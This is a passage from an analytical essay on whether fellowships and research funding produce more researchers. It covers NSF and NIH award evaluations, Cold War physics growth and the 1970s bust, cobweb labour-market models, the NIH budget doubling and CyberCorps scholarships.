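Surveys depend on who replies, so Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and D’Agostino (2021), in *Training across the academy*, used public records instead. They matched fellows and honourable mentions from 1995 to 2005 by sex, subject and university, and then by other characteristics, including whether they had published before applying. They traced the degrees, first jobs and publications of the remaining 3,678 people for ten years after the award.

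The table gives the raw shares, followed by the estimated effect of the fellowship after further statistical adjustment.

| Outcome | Fellows | Honourable mentions | Adjusted effect, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished a doctorate | 87% | 82% | +2.5 | 0.7 to 4.3 |
| First job in research of any kind | 86% | 87% | −1.2 | −3.7 to 1.3 |
| First job a postdoc | 47% | 41% | +5.7 | 2.2 to 9.2 |
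| First job in academic research | 54% | 48% | +4.3 | 0.6 to 8.0 |
| First job on the tenure track | 11% | 11% | −1.0 | −3.4 to 1.4 |

The fellowship moved some people towards universities, especially towards postdocs, but it did not raise the share whose first job was in research. The second row counts work in both company and university laboratories as research, and the fellowship seems mainly to have shifted people from the former to the latter. This is discouraging for a field that needs more researchers, wherever they work.

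This rough calculation combines the rows and assumes that nobody who dropped out became a researcher. Among honourable mentions, 82 percent finished and 87 percent of those with known jobs went into research, so about 71 in every 100 became researchers. Adding the fellowship's estimated effects gives 84.5 percent finishing and 85.8 percent of those going into research, or between 72 and 73 in every 100. The fellowship therefore added about one researcher per 100 fellows, with a margin of error of two or three either way. NIH's Associate Training Program added about 15 researchers per 100.

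The evidence on publications is more favourable. Ten years after the award, fellows had published an average of 5.9 papers, compared with 4.6 for applicants who received honourable mentions, although the two groups had published at similar rates before the award. Fellows also had more citations and more co-authors. The fellowship may therefore do more to help fellows produce research than to recruit people into science, and the same may have been true at NIH.

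### Were the runners-up really comparable?

NSF did not choose between fellows and honourable mentions at random. Within the middle group, its staff considered the overall balance of awards, and one of the programme's stated aims was to broaden participation in science. Bartolone and colleagues adjusted for the characteristics they could measure, but acknowledge that unmeasured differences could still explain the results.

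Repeat applications are a less obvious problem. Someone who received an honourable mention one year could apply again and win. The NORC evaluation counted such people as fellows, and Graddy-Reed and colleagues removed them. Either way, the honourable-mention group lost some of its most determined members, or those whose work had improved most in a year, which would make the fellowship look more effective than it was.

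Another weakness of NORC's estimates for later careers is that they adjust for people's highest degree and type of job, both of which the fellowship may have changed. If a fellowship helps someone finish a doctorate and the doctorate leads to more papers, comparing people with the same degree hides that benefit. It can also make the groups differ in other ways, because someone who received an honourable mention and finished without the fellowship may have been unusually persistent.

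Comparing fellows with students who received an honourable mention probably biases these studies' estimates of a fellowship's effect downward. A mention looks good on a CV and may help a student win other funding, so a comparison with students who received no recognition might show a larger effect.

### One estimate at the cutoff, step by step

Studies of postdoctoral awards can use regression discontinuity when they have the reviewers' scores. An example with invented numbers shows how an evaluator uses the scores to make an estimate.

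Suppose an agency scores applicants from 0 to 100 and can afford to fund only those who score at least 70. Over the next five years, funded applicants publish an average of 2.25 more papers than unfunded ones. But they also scored an average of 25 points higher, and each extra point is associated with 0.05 more papers, whether or not the applicant is funded. Differences in quality therefore account for 25 × 0.05, or 1.25, of the 2.25 papers.

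The evaluator wouldn't know this in advance, so she plots number of papers against score for applicants who scored between, say, 55 and 85. She fits one line to the applicants below 70 and another to those above. At the cutoff, the lower line reaches 4.8 papers and the upper line starts at 5.5, a jump of 0.7 papers.

That would be the effect of funding if everyone above 70 had won and everyone below had lost. In practice, staff sometimes depart from the order of the scores, as they did at NIH. Suppose that just below the cutoff 15 percent of applicants receive money, and just above it 85 percent do. Crossing the line then raises the chance of funding by 70 points rather than 100, and the evaluator divides one jump by the other:

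effect of funding = (5.5 − 4.8) / (0.85 − 0.15) = 1.0 paper

Dividing also increases the uncertainty. If the jump in papers has a standard error of 0.3, the estimated effect has a standard error of about 0.43, and its 95 percent interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.8 papers. Such studies therefore need thousands of applicants to estimate small effects precisely.

A placebo test on applicants' earlier papers could show whether staff were picking the better applicants among those with similar scores. But even an unbiased estimate would apply only to people whose funding depended on which side of the cutoff they scored, not to those whom staff would have funded or refused whatever their score.

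### What postdoctoral and early-career awards did

Jacob and Lefgren's actual estimate was also that NIH's postdoctoral fellowship added about one paper in five years. They set the cutoff at the point where the money would have run out if NIH had funded applicants in order of score. The extra paper was a 20 percent increase, so applicants would have published about five papers in those years without the fellowship. Applicants who could publish that much without it had evidently found another way to stay in research.

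A researcher's papers don't show whether they went on to lead a laboratory. Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues, who criticised the use of a cutoff for this fellowship, had earlier studied its effect on later grants. Their 2018 working paper, *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career*, estimated that the fellowship raised the chance of receiving any later NIH research award by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points, and the chance of receiving an R01 by 4.6 to 6.1 points.

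That is about five more R01 holders for every 100 fellows, a better return than the graduate fellowship appears to give. At about $49,000 per fellow a year for two years, each additional R01 holder costs between $1.6 million and $2.1 million. But some fellows could be winning R01s that would otherwise go to other researchers, because NIH has a limited budget for these grants.

A Dutch study shows how an early award can lead to further awards without making its winner a better scientist. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, used review scores to compare recent doctoral graduates who fell just above and just below the funding threshold of a €2 billion national grant programme. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much research money as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000. This money came from later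 competitions, where funding one applicant usually means turning down another.

There was no sign that winners did better in later grant competitions because of what they had achieved with the first grant. Winning itself seems to have been an advantage. Part of the gap between winners and losers arose because losers applied for later grants less often, so rejection can drive away some people who were nearly good enough to fund. Very selective fellowships in an urgent field may discourage more promising people than they support, but nobody has measured this.

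Some awards have had no detectable effect. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President’s Grants for Young Scientists* compared Russian medical researchers who won a presidential grant with applicants who did not. The winners' papers and citations increased no more than those of the other applicants, and the winners were no more likely to defend a higher doctorate. Pooling this result with comparisons from the United States, Germany, Norway and Denmark gave a small positive effect. The study attributes even that to winners who already published often and whose output would have grown anyway.

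More money for postdocs can also lead people to remain postdocs for longer. Congress doubled NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003, and *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* compared postdocs in biomedicine with those in other fields before and after. The average time in the latest postdoc rose by about four months in biomedicine and fell by about two months elsewhere. This comparison is weaker than the others because the job markets in these fields may have changed for other reasons. But it fits research reviewed by Heggeness and colleagues in 2023, which found that longer postdocs did not lead to better academic jobs. Without more permanent posts, funding postdocs may increase the number of people waiting for one.

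### Why the effects are small

A fellowship for people who have already chosen science can add few researchers. If about 71 of 100 runners-up become researchers without it, the money could add at most 29 more, and some of those 29 will have left because they disliked research or found a better job. The comparable rate for the NIH associates programme was lower, at 54 percent, probably because of the draft.

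The runners-up had support too. American science departments usually pay their graduate students to assist with research or teaching. Graddy-Reed and colleagues cite a 2018 survey in which 36 percent of science and engineering students relied mainly on research assistantships and 21 percent on teaching assistantships. So for many students the alternative to a fellowship is a paid assistantship. Where the alternative is no money, as it may be in a young field with few professors and few grants, a fellowship could have a much larger effect. We can't tell from these studies how much larger, because their applicants came mostly from well-funded departments.

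The cost per additional scientist is also hard to work out when a fellowship replaces another salary. A fellowship cost $138,000 in 2021, so if fellowships add 2.5 doctorates per 100 fellows, each additional doctorate costs about $5.5 million. That figure is too high, because the department no longer has to pay the fellow. University administrators told Bartolone and colleagues that this freed money for other students. If a department used the money to admit one more person, the fellowship might have produced a scientist who never held it. A comparison of fellows with honourable mentions would not count that person, and it would understate the benefit further if the honourable mentions themselves received the money.

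These results also do not describe the strongest applicants. Between 1994 and 2011, about 54 percent of fellows came from the top group. NORC left that group out of its estimates because everyone in it had won, so there was nobody to compare them with. The omission matters a great deal for a funder deciding whether to start or close a programme, but less for one deciding whether to add places, because extra places would go to people near the present cutoff, whose outcomes the studies measure.

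Graddy-Reed and colleagues tried to measure the fellowship's effect on the strongest researchers by separately analysing the 184 people who published most in their broad area of science. In this group, the fellowship had no positive effect on the number of papers, and they suggest that average students account for most of the benefit. But they picked the group by total publications, including those that came after the award. If the fellowship turned an average student into a prolific one, that student would be counted among the top performers and the analysis would miss the effect. The result is therefore poor evidence about applicants who looked strongest when they applied.

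### Did the money change what people studied?

None of these studies measured whether funding drew people into a subject they would not otherwise have worked on. For a field that has suddenly become important, that effect matters more than whether fellows finish their doctorates. A funder who wants more people in a neglected field may be content to take them from another science, but the evaluations treat the choice of science as settled before the award.

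Graddy-Reed and colleagues paired each fellow with honourable mentions in the same subject at the same university. This makes the pairs more alike, but it also means the study could not detect whether a fellowship changed anyone's subject. The NIH studies have a similar limitation, since they followed people who had all applied to work in biomedicine and counted their papers or NIH grants regardless of topic.

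The closest evidence comes from the NORC survey, which asked whether people had changed their field of study during graduate school. The fellowship had no detectable effect on switching. Fewer than 8 percent of fellows in any period had switched, even though they could take their money to another university. But NSF offers these fellowships across nearly all of science and does not pay anyone to switch, so this result doesn't predict what would happen if a funder restricted the money to one new field. The National Defense Education Act and the interdisciplinary training grants in bioinformatics are closer to that case.

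The money did change how people worked within their subject. Middle-ranked fellows reported slightly more freedom to choose their own research projects than honourable mentions, and slightly less training and instruction. They were also less likely to work for pay. Despite this independence, fellows were about 4 percentage points more likely than honourable mentions to publish with their supervisors.

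Fellowships could help a new field by letting students choose topics for which their supervisors have no grant. One supervisor told Graddy-Reed and colleagues that a fellow had allowed the laboratory to take its research in a new direction. This single comment doesn't show how often that happens, or whether the new directions lead to urgent subjects.

It would not be difficult to measure whether a fellowship restricted to a new field brings researchers into that field. An evaluator could use the subject terms on published papers, as Azoulay and colleagues did, to compare what narrow winners and narrow losers worked on before and after they applied. The fellowship recruited people to the field if most of the losers went back to their old subjects, but not if most of them ended up in the field anyway.

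## Did Cold War money create scientists, and what happened when it fell?

Between 1945 and the late 1960s, the US government paid for an enormous expansion of physical science, and universities produced physicists faster than ever before. The money probably caused much of that growth, but it reached students more through research contracts than through fellowships. Spending and the number of new jobs both fell around 1970. By 1973 about 6,000 people with physics doctorates, roughly a quarter of the total, were working outside physics.

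### Physics before Sputnik

In the 1930s, the number of physics doctorates awarded each year in the United States was growing at a rate that would double it in eighteen years. *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas* (Kaiser, 2012) reports that between 1945 and 1951 the number doubled every 1.7 years, faster than in any other field. By the mid-1950s, American universities needed two years to produce as many physics doctorates as they had between 1861 and 1929. The number of universities awarding them rose from 52 in 1950 to 78 in 1960 and 148 in 1970.

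Federal science fellowships can't explain the first and fastest part of this growth, because NSF's programme began only in 1952. Over two million veterans entered higher education after the war, many with support from the GI Bill. Some of the early surge must also have come from people finishing degrees the war had interrupted.

Research contracts outlasted the wave of veterans. According to Kaiser's *Cold War Classroom* (2020), the military provided 96 percent of the money for academic physics research in 1949 and 98 percent in 1954. Professors used part of this money to pay graduate students as assistants. Kaiser concludes that the Defense Department funded the education of nearly all American physics graduate students after the war.

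NSF fellowships supported far fewer people. The National Science Foundation's *Sixth Annual Report* (1956) lists 775 awards to graduate students for 1956–57, including 172 in physics and astronomy, 182 in chemistry and 194 in the life sciences. Another 150 went to postdocs and senior scientists.

The contracts were meant to buy research, but their supporters also came to defend them as a way to train people. In *Why There Is a Job Shortage* (1970), Gruner recalled years when everyone assumed that demand for scientists was inexhaustible. Advocates of bigger research budgets often argued that graduate students needed the work for their training, whether or not anyone urgently needed the results.

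### Soviet studies

Foundations took the lead in Soviet studies, another field that the Cold War made urgent. The Rockefeller Foundation helped Columbia University open its Russian Institute in 1946, and the Carnegie Corporation supported Harvard's Russian Research Center from 1948. In the early 1950s, the Ford Foundation began funding graduate fellowships in the study of foreign regions.

The foundations had to pay for centres as well as fellowships, because few universities had anyone to supervise the fellows. In physics, NSF could offer fellowships alone. The centres could start work before they had trained anyone, by hiring people who already knew the Soviet Union. Two Russian expatriates, Nicholas DeWitt at Harvard and Alexander Korol at MIT's Center for International Studies, wrote two of the best-known early studies of Soviet scientific training.

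Both foundations and the US government helped build Soviet studies. Kaiser notes that the CIA secretly funded both DeWitt's centre and Korol's. Congress began openly supporting area studies, the study of particular foreign regions, through the National Defense Education Act in 1958, about a decade after the foundations started funding Soviet studies.

### The manpower gap and the 1958 Act

DeWitt's first book, published in 1955, appeared to show that the Soviet Union was graduating two to three times as many people in science and engineering as the United States. He qualified the comparison with warnings, including that many of the Soviet graduates had studied by post without ever working in a laboratory. Korol thought the risk of misunderstanding so great that he refused to put the two countries' figures side by side.

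Officials from the CIA and the Defense Department repeated the ratio in speeches and to Congress without the warnings, and newspapers put it on their front pages. After Sputnik, leading physicists used it to argue for more training. Kaiser later went back to DeWitt's tables and found that the ratio held only for engineering, agriculture and health combined, excluding science and mathematics. When he counted science, mathematics and engineering instead, the Soviet advantage shrank by a factor of ten. In physics alone, the United States was producing twice as many graduates as the Soviet Union.

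Congress passed the National Defense Education Act in September 1958. It released about $1 billion (nearly $8 billion in 2011 prices) for education in fields that Congress considered important to defence, including science, mathematics, engineering and area studies. In its first four years the Act paid for 7,000 graduate fellowships, or about 1,750 a year, more than twice as many as the NSF awarded to graduate students in 1956–57. It also helped about half a million undergraduates, mainly with loans, and gave grants to universities.

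Just before the Act, American universities were awarding about 2,500 doctorates a year in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences. Kaiser compares the 1,750 fellowships with this number and concludes that the country's capacity to fund graduate students in the physical sciences immediately rose by 70 percent. That estimate is probably too high, because some of the fellowships went to other fields and the calculation compares students starting a doctorate with the smaller number finishing one.

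The fellowships were also meant to produce college teachers. The Office of Education's ten-year report on them is titled *NDEA fellowships for college teaching, 1958-68* (Lindquist, 1971). By that standard, a fellow who taught at a small college and did no research would have been a success.

If the Act's fellowships had the same effect as NSF's Graduate Research Fellowship in later decades, about 2.5 extra doctorates per 100 fellows, then 7,000 fellowships produced only 175 extra doctorates. That rate may be about right for physics, where a student without a fellowship could usually find a paid place on a research contract, but it is probably too low for subjects with few contracts. The estimate also leaves out the Act's grants to universities, which may have let them admit more students.

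### How much of the rise did the money cause?

Kaiser's best evidence that American policy mattered comes from other countries. Britain and Canada had worked with the United States on the atomic bomb and had similar universities, and their output of physics doctorates also grew very quickly just after the war. But Sputnik brought no new surge of physicists in either country. Over the following decade, physics doctorates grew at the same rate as doctorates in all fields in Britain, and more slowly in Canada. In the United States, physics kept growing faster than other fields. The Soviet Union was the closest match to the American pattern, with the number of physicists entering the workforce growing by 10.7 percent a year between 1951 and 1974.

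Excitement about physics therefore doesn't fully explain the growth after Sputnik. But the comparison with Britain and Canada can't show which American policy was responsible, because both countries lacked several of them at once. Neither had anything like the Pentagon's research budget or the 1958 Act, and neither was drafting young men for Vietnam.

The baby boom is easier to rule out as a cause of the growth in physics doctorates. Its first members reached college in 1964, when the number of first-year students jumped by 37 percent, and few of them could have finished a doctorate before the early 1970s. By then the number of physics doctorates had already peaked. Most people who finished one in the 1960s were born in the 1930s, when American birth rates were low, so the small size of their generation, if anything, held the numbers down.

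Draft deferments probably helped. For about twenty years, a man who stayed in a science course could usually put off military service, which gave him a reason to start a doctorate and stay in it. The deferments would have kept men in other sciences too, so they don't explain why physics grew fastest. But research money and deferments may have strengthened each other, because the contracts paid for the places where students could wait out the draft.

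University posts were both a cause and a result of the growth, because every new doctoral programme hired physicists, who then trained more of them. About half of American physicists worked in universities, and in 1968 most new lecturers and professors filled newly created posts. Kaiser does not try to divide the growth among fellowships, contracts, deferments and new posts, which would be difficult because all four rose together. The timing and the sums involved suggest that research contracts were more important than fellowships, and both depended on universities' willingness to expand.

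### The fall

Physics doctorates peaked in 1971 and had fallen by 47 percent by 1980. Optica, the optics society, gives a somewhat smaller drop, from about 1,600 a year at the peak to about 1,000 at the end of the decade. Mathematics doctorates fell by 42 percent, chemistry by 31 percent and engineering by 30 percent, but doctorates in all fields together fell by only 8 percent. History doctorates, which had never depended on military contracts, fell by 39 percent, so the loss of defence money can't have been the only cause.

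Several things went wrong for physics within a few years. Defense Department auditors questioned whether basic research on campuses was worth the cost, and students protesting against the Vietnam War wanted the military off campus. From 1967 the government began to withdraw students' draft deferments. Then better relations with the Soviet Union and a weak economy led to cuts in defence and education.

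Jobs for new physicists became scarce before universities reduced the number they trained. Into the mid-1960s, more employers than job seekers registered with the American Institute of Physics' placement service, and a 1964 report predicted that a shortage of graduates would bring physics to a crisis by 1970. At the American Physical Society's annual meeting in 1968, nearly 1,000 applicants competed for 253 advertised jobs. Its April meeting in 1970 had 1,010 applicants for 63 jobs, and in 1971 there were 1,053 for 53.

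These ratios make the market look worse than it was, because employers with plenty of applicants do not need to advertise at a conference. Lee Grodzins, a physicist at MIT, published a count of actual hires in the American Physical Society's *Summary and Informal Proceedings of the Conference on Tradition and Change* (1975). Physics departments hired between 1,100 and 1,200 new faculty in autumn 1968 and about half that in autumn 1973.

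Hiring halved even though the number of physics faculty hardly changed between 1967 and 1974. For example, a field with 1,000 posts that grows by 7 percent a year and loses 3 percent of its people annually to retirement and other jobs needs 100 newcomers a year. If it stops growing, it needs only 30, even without dismissals or budget cuts. A training system built for a growing field will therefore produce far too many people as soon as the growth ends.

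The largest cohorts in physics graduated at just that point. Universities awarded about as many physics doctorates in the five years from 1969 to 1973 as in the nine years before. Most of those graduates had begun when a generation of physicists had grown used to "automatic careers", as Alpher, Fiske and Porter put it in *Physics manpower*.

### Where the physicists went

Very few physics PhDs ended up unemployed. Using a national survey from 1973, Grodzins estimated that the United States had trained about 23,600 of them, and that only about 300 were out of work and looking for a job. About 17,000 people were employed as physicists, but there would have been at least 23,000 if their number had kept growing at the previous rate.

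Of the roughly 6,000 working outside physics, 45 percent were in engineering, 10 percent in the biosciences and 6 percent in computer science. Nearly 1,000 had left science completely. Basic research was the main activity of 13 percent of those who left physics, compared with 28 percent of those who stayed.

Grodzins thought that most of the displaced physicists had found work as demanding as the work they had wanted. He called their story an overwhelming success, though he acknowledged that it included ruined careers. The training had not been wasted for a government that wanted a technically skilled population, but a funder who had paid for physicists would have lost a quarter of them. Neighbouring fields gained people who needed little more than conversion training.

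The size of the loss depends on how broadly physics is defined. One survey of people with doctorates in nuclear physics found that only 11 percent had left the subject. When Grodzins also counted those working on reactors and in medical physics as having left, the figure rose to between 23 and 25 percent. Measures of retention in any new field will have the same problem, particularly if its boundaries are still unclear.

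People at the start of their careers were hurt most. In the mid-1960s, an assistant professor refused promotion in a department with a doctoral programme had about a two in five chance of moving to a faculty job elsewhere. By the early 1970s, the chance was one in six. Departments that could not hire also grew older. A National Academies review of physics in the 1980s described an ageing academic community, with fewer physicists regularly doing basic research and many new graduates still leaving for other fields.

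### The cobweb

The economist Richard Freeman studied the physics job market in *Supply and Salary Adjustments to the Changing Science Manpower Market* (1975). He explained cycles in technical professions with the cobweb model, which he developed most fully for engineers. Students choose a field based on its current pay and jobs, but they enter the job market several years later. A shortage therefore attracts too many people, the glut puts off the next group, and another shortage follows. The model gets its name from the cobweb shape this cycle makes on a graph of pay against the number of workers.

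Suppose that 1,000 people finish a physics doctorate each year, that employers hire all of them at a salary of $60,000, and that a doctorate takes six years. For every $1,000 that the salary rises, employers want 25 fewer graduates, and 20 more students start a doctorate who will go on to finish it. Then a new government programme makes employers want 450 more graduates at any given salary. With the salary in thousands of dollars, the market follows two rules:

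number hired = 1,450 − 25 × (salary − 60)

number graduating six years later = 1,000 + 20 × (salary − 60)

At first there are still only 1,000 graduates, so employers bid the salary up to $78,000. Students see that figure and enrol in large numbers. The table shows what happens to later cohorts.

| Year | New graduates | Starting salary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $78,000 |
| 6 | 1,360 | $63,600 |
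| 12 | 1,072 | $75,100 |
| 18 | 1,302 | $65,900 |
| Eventually | 1,200 | $70,000 |

The swings get smaller because students in this example respond less strongly to pay than employers do, and they would grow if students responded more strongly. Real swings should also be gentler than these, because pay depends on the total number of scientists, and new graduates are a small part of that total.

The cobweb alone turns a boom into a disappointment, but a slump like the one in 1970 also requires a loss of demand. If the government cancelled its programme in year 6, just as the 1,360 graduates were leaving university, the salary would fall to $45,600, well below its level before the boom. Physics students who enrolled in 1965 were unlucky in both ways, because their cohort was very large and the government changed its mind while they were studying.

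Kaiser thinks a speculative bubble describes the physics boom better than the cobweb model does. He notes that neither Freeman's model nor its successors have ever accurately predicted the supply of and demand for scientists. In a bubble, enthusiasm raises prices, and rising prices create more enthusiasm. Similarly, journalists and officials exaggerated DeWitt's ratio, physicists amplified it, and Congress then spent money that made physics look even more attractive. Students in the cobweb model misjudge the future because training takes so long, but in Kaiser's account policymakers also misjudged the present and could have corrected their mistake by reading DeWitt's tables.

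### Do students look ahead?

The cobweb model requires students to make the same mistake repeatedly. In *Why are wages less stable in skilled professions?*, 80,000 Hours accepts that training takes time but doubts that students ignore their chosen profession's past wages. If the students in the example had understood the market, they would have realised that many others were also enrolling. About 1,200 would have graduated in year 6, the salary would have settled at $70,000, and there would have been no cycle.

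Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, argue that American engineering students look ahead to some extent. In their model, engineers' pay depends on how many engineers there are and how much employers need them, while the number of new students depends on what they expect to earn over their careers compared with other professions. They found that enrolment was remarkably sensitive to career prospects, and that a model in which students partly forecast future demand fitted the data reasonably well. One sign of foresight is that students are less likely to enter engineering schools when many others are already enrolled.

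Ryoo and Rosen conclude that governments should not subsidise technical training ahead of demand unless they know more about the future market than students and employers do. Anyone who funds training for a field because it will soon matter more than people realise is claiming to know more. That claim can be right, but in 1958 the American government acted on a statistic that was wrong about physics, and in 1970 it could not say how many physicists it wanted.

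Ryoo and Rosen's result may not apply to researchers. Most engineers in their data needed only a four-year bachelor's degree, and it is easier to predict the job market four years ahead than eight or ten. Participants at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment* pointed out that research grants create demand for graduate students as laboratory workers, whether or not there will be jobs for them afterwards. They also suggested that students may overestimate their own chances of success, and so enter a field even when they know that typical earnings are low.

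Students may lack the information they need to judge their job prospects. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, had an assistant pose as an applicant to ten leading American graduate departments in each of six subjects, including physics and computer science. None of the 60 departments sent figures on what its graduates earned, even after a second request. Seven of ten business schools included salaries in their first packet.

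Enrolment data alone may not settle the dispute. *Cobweb versus Rational Expectations Models* found that a cobweb model fitted people's choice of occupation almost as well as a model in which they looked ahead, even though demand was changing in ways they could have predicted. But the two models gave strikingly different results when the study used them to simulate what would happen next. A funder could therefore have a model that describes the past well and still be badly wrong about the effects of a new programme.

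Immigration can shorten the cycle regardless of what students expect. The National Academies' *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) notes that the United States expanded temporary visas for skilled workers in 1990. Employers have since been able to add engineers within about a year, instead of waiting for a new class to graduate.

### Did research money buy research or higher pay?

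If the number of scientists can't grow quickly, new research money will partly go to raising the pay of existing scientists. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, tested this by comparing federal research spending with scientists' wages in census surveys. Most research spending goes on salaries, and he found that spending increases raised wages significantly, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, who did a lot of defence work.

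Federal research spending rose by 11 percent as a share of the economy during the defence build-up of 1980 to 1984. Goolsbee's estimates imply that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2 percent and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5 percent. With an 11 percent larger budget, a laboratory that employed only physicists could therefore afford only 4.5 percent more of their time. He calculated that the usual studies, which ignore this effect, may have overstated the benefits of research spending by 30 to 50 percent. Higher pay also makes research more expensive for companies without government funding, so some of them will do less of it.

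Romer took this as a reason to fund training instead. He argued that since the 1980s the United States had used tax credits and grants to encourage companies to do more research, without asking where the additional scientists would come from. Spending on researchers equals their number multiplied by their pay, so if their number is fixed, any increase in spending must go entirely into higher pay.

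He thought universities were the main obstacle. About 12 percent of white students entered American universities intending to major in natural science, but only 8 percent graduated in it. For engineering, the figures were 9 and 5 percent. Departments had little reason to prevent these losses, because more science students would mean more teaching. They also marked severely. At 21 selective universities, 54 percent of students in certain second-level mathematics courses got an A or a B, compared with 85 percent in English.

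Romer proposed paying universities about $10,000 for each additional science or engineering graduate. He also wanted to offer promising school leavers $20,000 a year for three years of graduate study if they first took a science or engineering degree. The government would choose who got the offer at random, so an evaluator could later see whether it had changed what they studied. Few such schemes have been designed so clearly to answer that question. The offer would also reach people before they had committed to science, unlike NSF fellowships, which go to people already applying to graduate school.

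Ryoo and Rosen found that the supply of engineers responds strongly to career prospects. Their finding differs from Romer's and Goolsbee's largely because of timing. Goolsbee measured what happens while the number of trained people is more or less fixed, whereas Ryoo and Rosen measured what happens once students have had time to respond. A funder who pays only for research should therefore expect to raise pay first and the number of researchers several years later. If the funding ends before new students finish training, the field gets higher pay followed by a glut of researchers.

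Even when the supply of researchers does respond to funding, faculty jobs may not keep pace, as happened in the United States in the 1980s and 1990s. American universities awarded about 12,500 doctorates a year in natural science and engineering in the mid-1980s and 19,000 in 1995. Foreign citizens accounted for roughly 4,500 of the 6,500 increase, which suggests that American students were slower to respond. Research grants paid for much of this growth by supporting graduate students as assistants. But the number of recent doctoral graduates with faculty jobs stayed at about 8,500, while the number in postdoctoral and other temporary university posts rose by 6,000.

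Romer argued that the country needed different training as well as more of it, so that graduates could do research in companies. His argument is weaker for a field with few private employers, where the same subsidy would put more people in competition for a limited number of university posts.

### The NIH doubling as a second test

Congress later funded a similar boom in biomedicine. NIH's budget grew from about $13.7 billion in 1998 to $28.1 billion in 2004 and then stopped growing. Blume-Kohout and Clack (2013) used this episode to test the cobweb model in *Are Graduate Students Rational?*. They also tried to separate the effect of better pay from the effect of funding for students, which Kaiser's history of physics does not do.

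They compared the number of people starting biomedical graduate programmes each year with scientists' pay and jobs that year, as the cobweb model would suggest, and then with pay and jobs six years later, when the students could expect to graduate. Pay and enrolment can affect each other, so they needed something that changed scientists' pay without directly changing the number of students, and they used drug companies' research spending from three and four years earlier.

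Students responded to current pay and job conditions, but there was no sign that they responded to what those conditions would be six years later. When biomedical scientists' pay rose by 1 percent relative to pay in other jobs open to biology and chemistry graduates, enrolment rose by about 3.4 percent. Funding for students had a separate effect. Each additional student supported by NIH, usually through a research grant, traineeship or fellowship, was associated with about one additional person starting graduate study that year.

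This weakly supports Freeman against Ryoo and Rosen, because the estimates rest on eight years of data. Also, in the tests of whether students looked ahead, the drug companies' spending predicted pay and jobs poorly, so those tests could easily have missed real foresight. The results don't show that students were foolish either, since few people in 2000 could have known that NIH's budget would stop growing in 2004.

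The extra students did not lead to a matching number of extra doctorates. Blume-Kohout and Clack found that the share of entrants who had finished was not significantly higher six years after a rise in pay. When the share of students with NIH support rose by 1 percent, doctorates per entrant fell by nearly 2 percent six years later. Combined with the increase in entrants, this would mean that extra funding reduced total doctorates by about 1 percent. That is hard to believe, and the estimate uses only five years of data.

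The fall in completion has more plausible explanations. Universities with more money may have admitted weaker applicants, and some students may have left with a master's degree because jobs were plentiful. Others may have taken longer because professors with large grants had work for them and they had less reason to leave. Fewer students finished on time when NIH support became more common in their fifth and sixth years, but more did when it became more common in their third and fourth years.

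Laboratories hired postdocs before the new students had graduated, and most of the increase in postdocs came from foreign scientists on temporary visas. From 2006, American universities produced new biomedical doctorates faster than the number of related jobs grew, and starting pay fell relative to pay in other work. Many biomedical graduates stayed in the laboratory as postdocs, whereas most of the physicists displaced in the 1970s had moved into engineering and other sciences within a few years.

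## Did cybersecurity scholarships produce researchers?

CyberCorps, the US government's cybersecurity scholarship, has put thousands of people into government security jobs, but few of them seem to be researchers. Only about 3.5 percent of its recent degrees were doctorates, or roughly 15 a year. Students must work for the government after graduating or pay the money back, which gives them less freedom than physicists had in 1970, when those who could not find research jobs could become engineers. When much of the government stopped hiring in 2025, CyberCorps graduates were left with no qualifying job and the prospect of a large debt.

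### What scholars get and what they owe

NSF gives grants to universities, which choose the scholars from among their students. According to NSF's *CyberCorps Scholarship for Service (SFS) 2025 Biennial Report* (2026), the scholarship pays for tuition, living costs and professional development for up to three years. Scholars must be US citizens or permanent residents and study full-time for a degree focused on cybersecurity. Most take a bachelor's or master's degree.

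After graduating, scholars owe the government a period of cybersecurity work as long as their scholarship, and they have to start within 18 months. At least 70 percent of scholars are supposed to join the federal executive branch. Up to 20 percent can work elsewhere in government or in federally funded research centres, and up to 10 percent can teach at a participating university. Jobs with ordinary government contractors don't count, even if the work is the same.

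Anyone who doesn't complete the service has to repay the scholarship. If they don't repay it, it becomes a student loan with interest running from the date of the award. NSF can cancel the obligation for death, permanent disability or extreme hardship, but it rarely does. It lists 21 releases between 2018 and 2025, of which 11 were partial and three were still pending.

Federal agencies can hire scholars without the usual open competition. This helps scholars find work quickly, but it also makes them more likely to displace equally good candidates from outside the programme, who may never get the chance to apply.

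### The placement rate

The first 31 students enrolled in autumn 2001. By October 2025, 6,146 people had enrolled and 5,341 had graduated. The National Security Agency (NSA) had hired 846 of them, more than any other employer. The Navy had hired 443, and MITRE, a non-profit company that runs research centres for the government, had hired 355.

Of the 2,979 scholars who started their first qualifying job between 2015 and October 2025, 55 percent did so within three months of graduating and about 82 percent within six.

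NSF reports a placement rate of 95.3 percent, or 4,724 of 4,959 people. The 4,959 excludes 410 graduates who were still looking for a job and had not yet reached the 18-month deadline. Including them lowers the rate to about 88 percent.

The number left out, 410, is unusually large, although it is reasonable to leave out someone who graduated last month. About 415 scholars a year had been graduating, and those who found work took between four and five months on average, so one would expect only about 150 to be looking at any time.

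NSF also breaks the placement rate down by year of enrolment, but those figures are unreliable. The yearly placements add up to 4,056, not the overall total of 4,724. NSF lists 462 of the 463 students who enrolled in 2023 as still studying in October 2025, although many of them must have been on master's courses that had ended. The yearly figures are probably out of date, so they can't show how recent classes have done.

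### Mostly practitioners

Between 2018 and 2025, about 55 percent of graduates earned master's degrees, 40 percent bachelor's degrees and 3.5 percent doctorates. NSF's *CyberCorps Scholarship for Service (SFS) 2023 Biennial Report* (2024) put the doctoral share at 5.4 percent for 2022 and 2023. Even that rate would mean only about 22 doctoral graduates a year.

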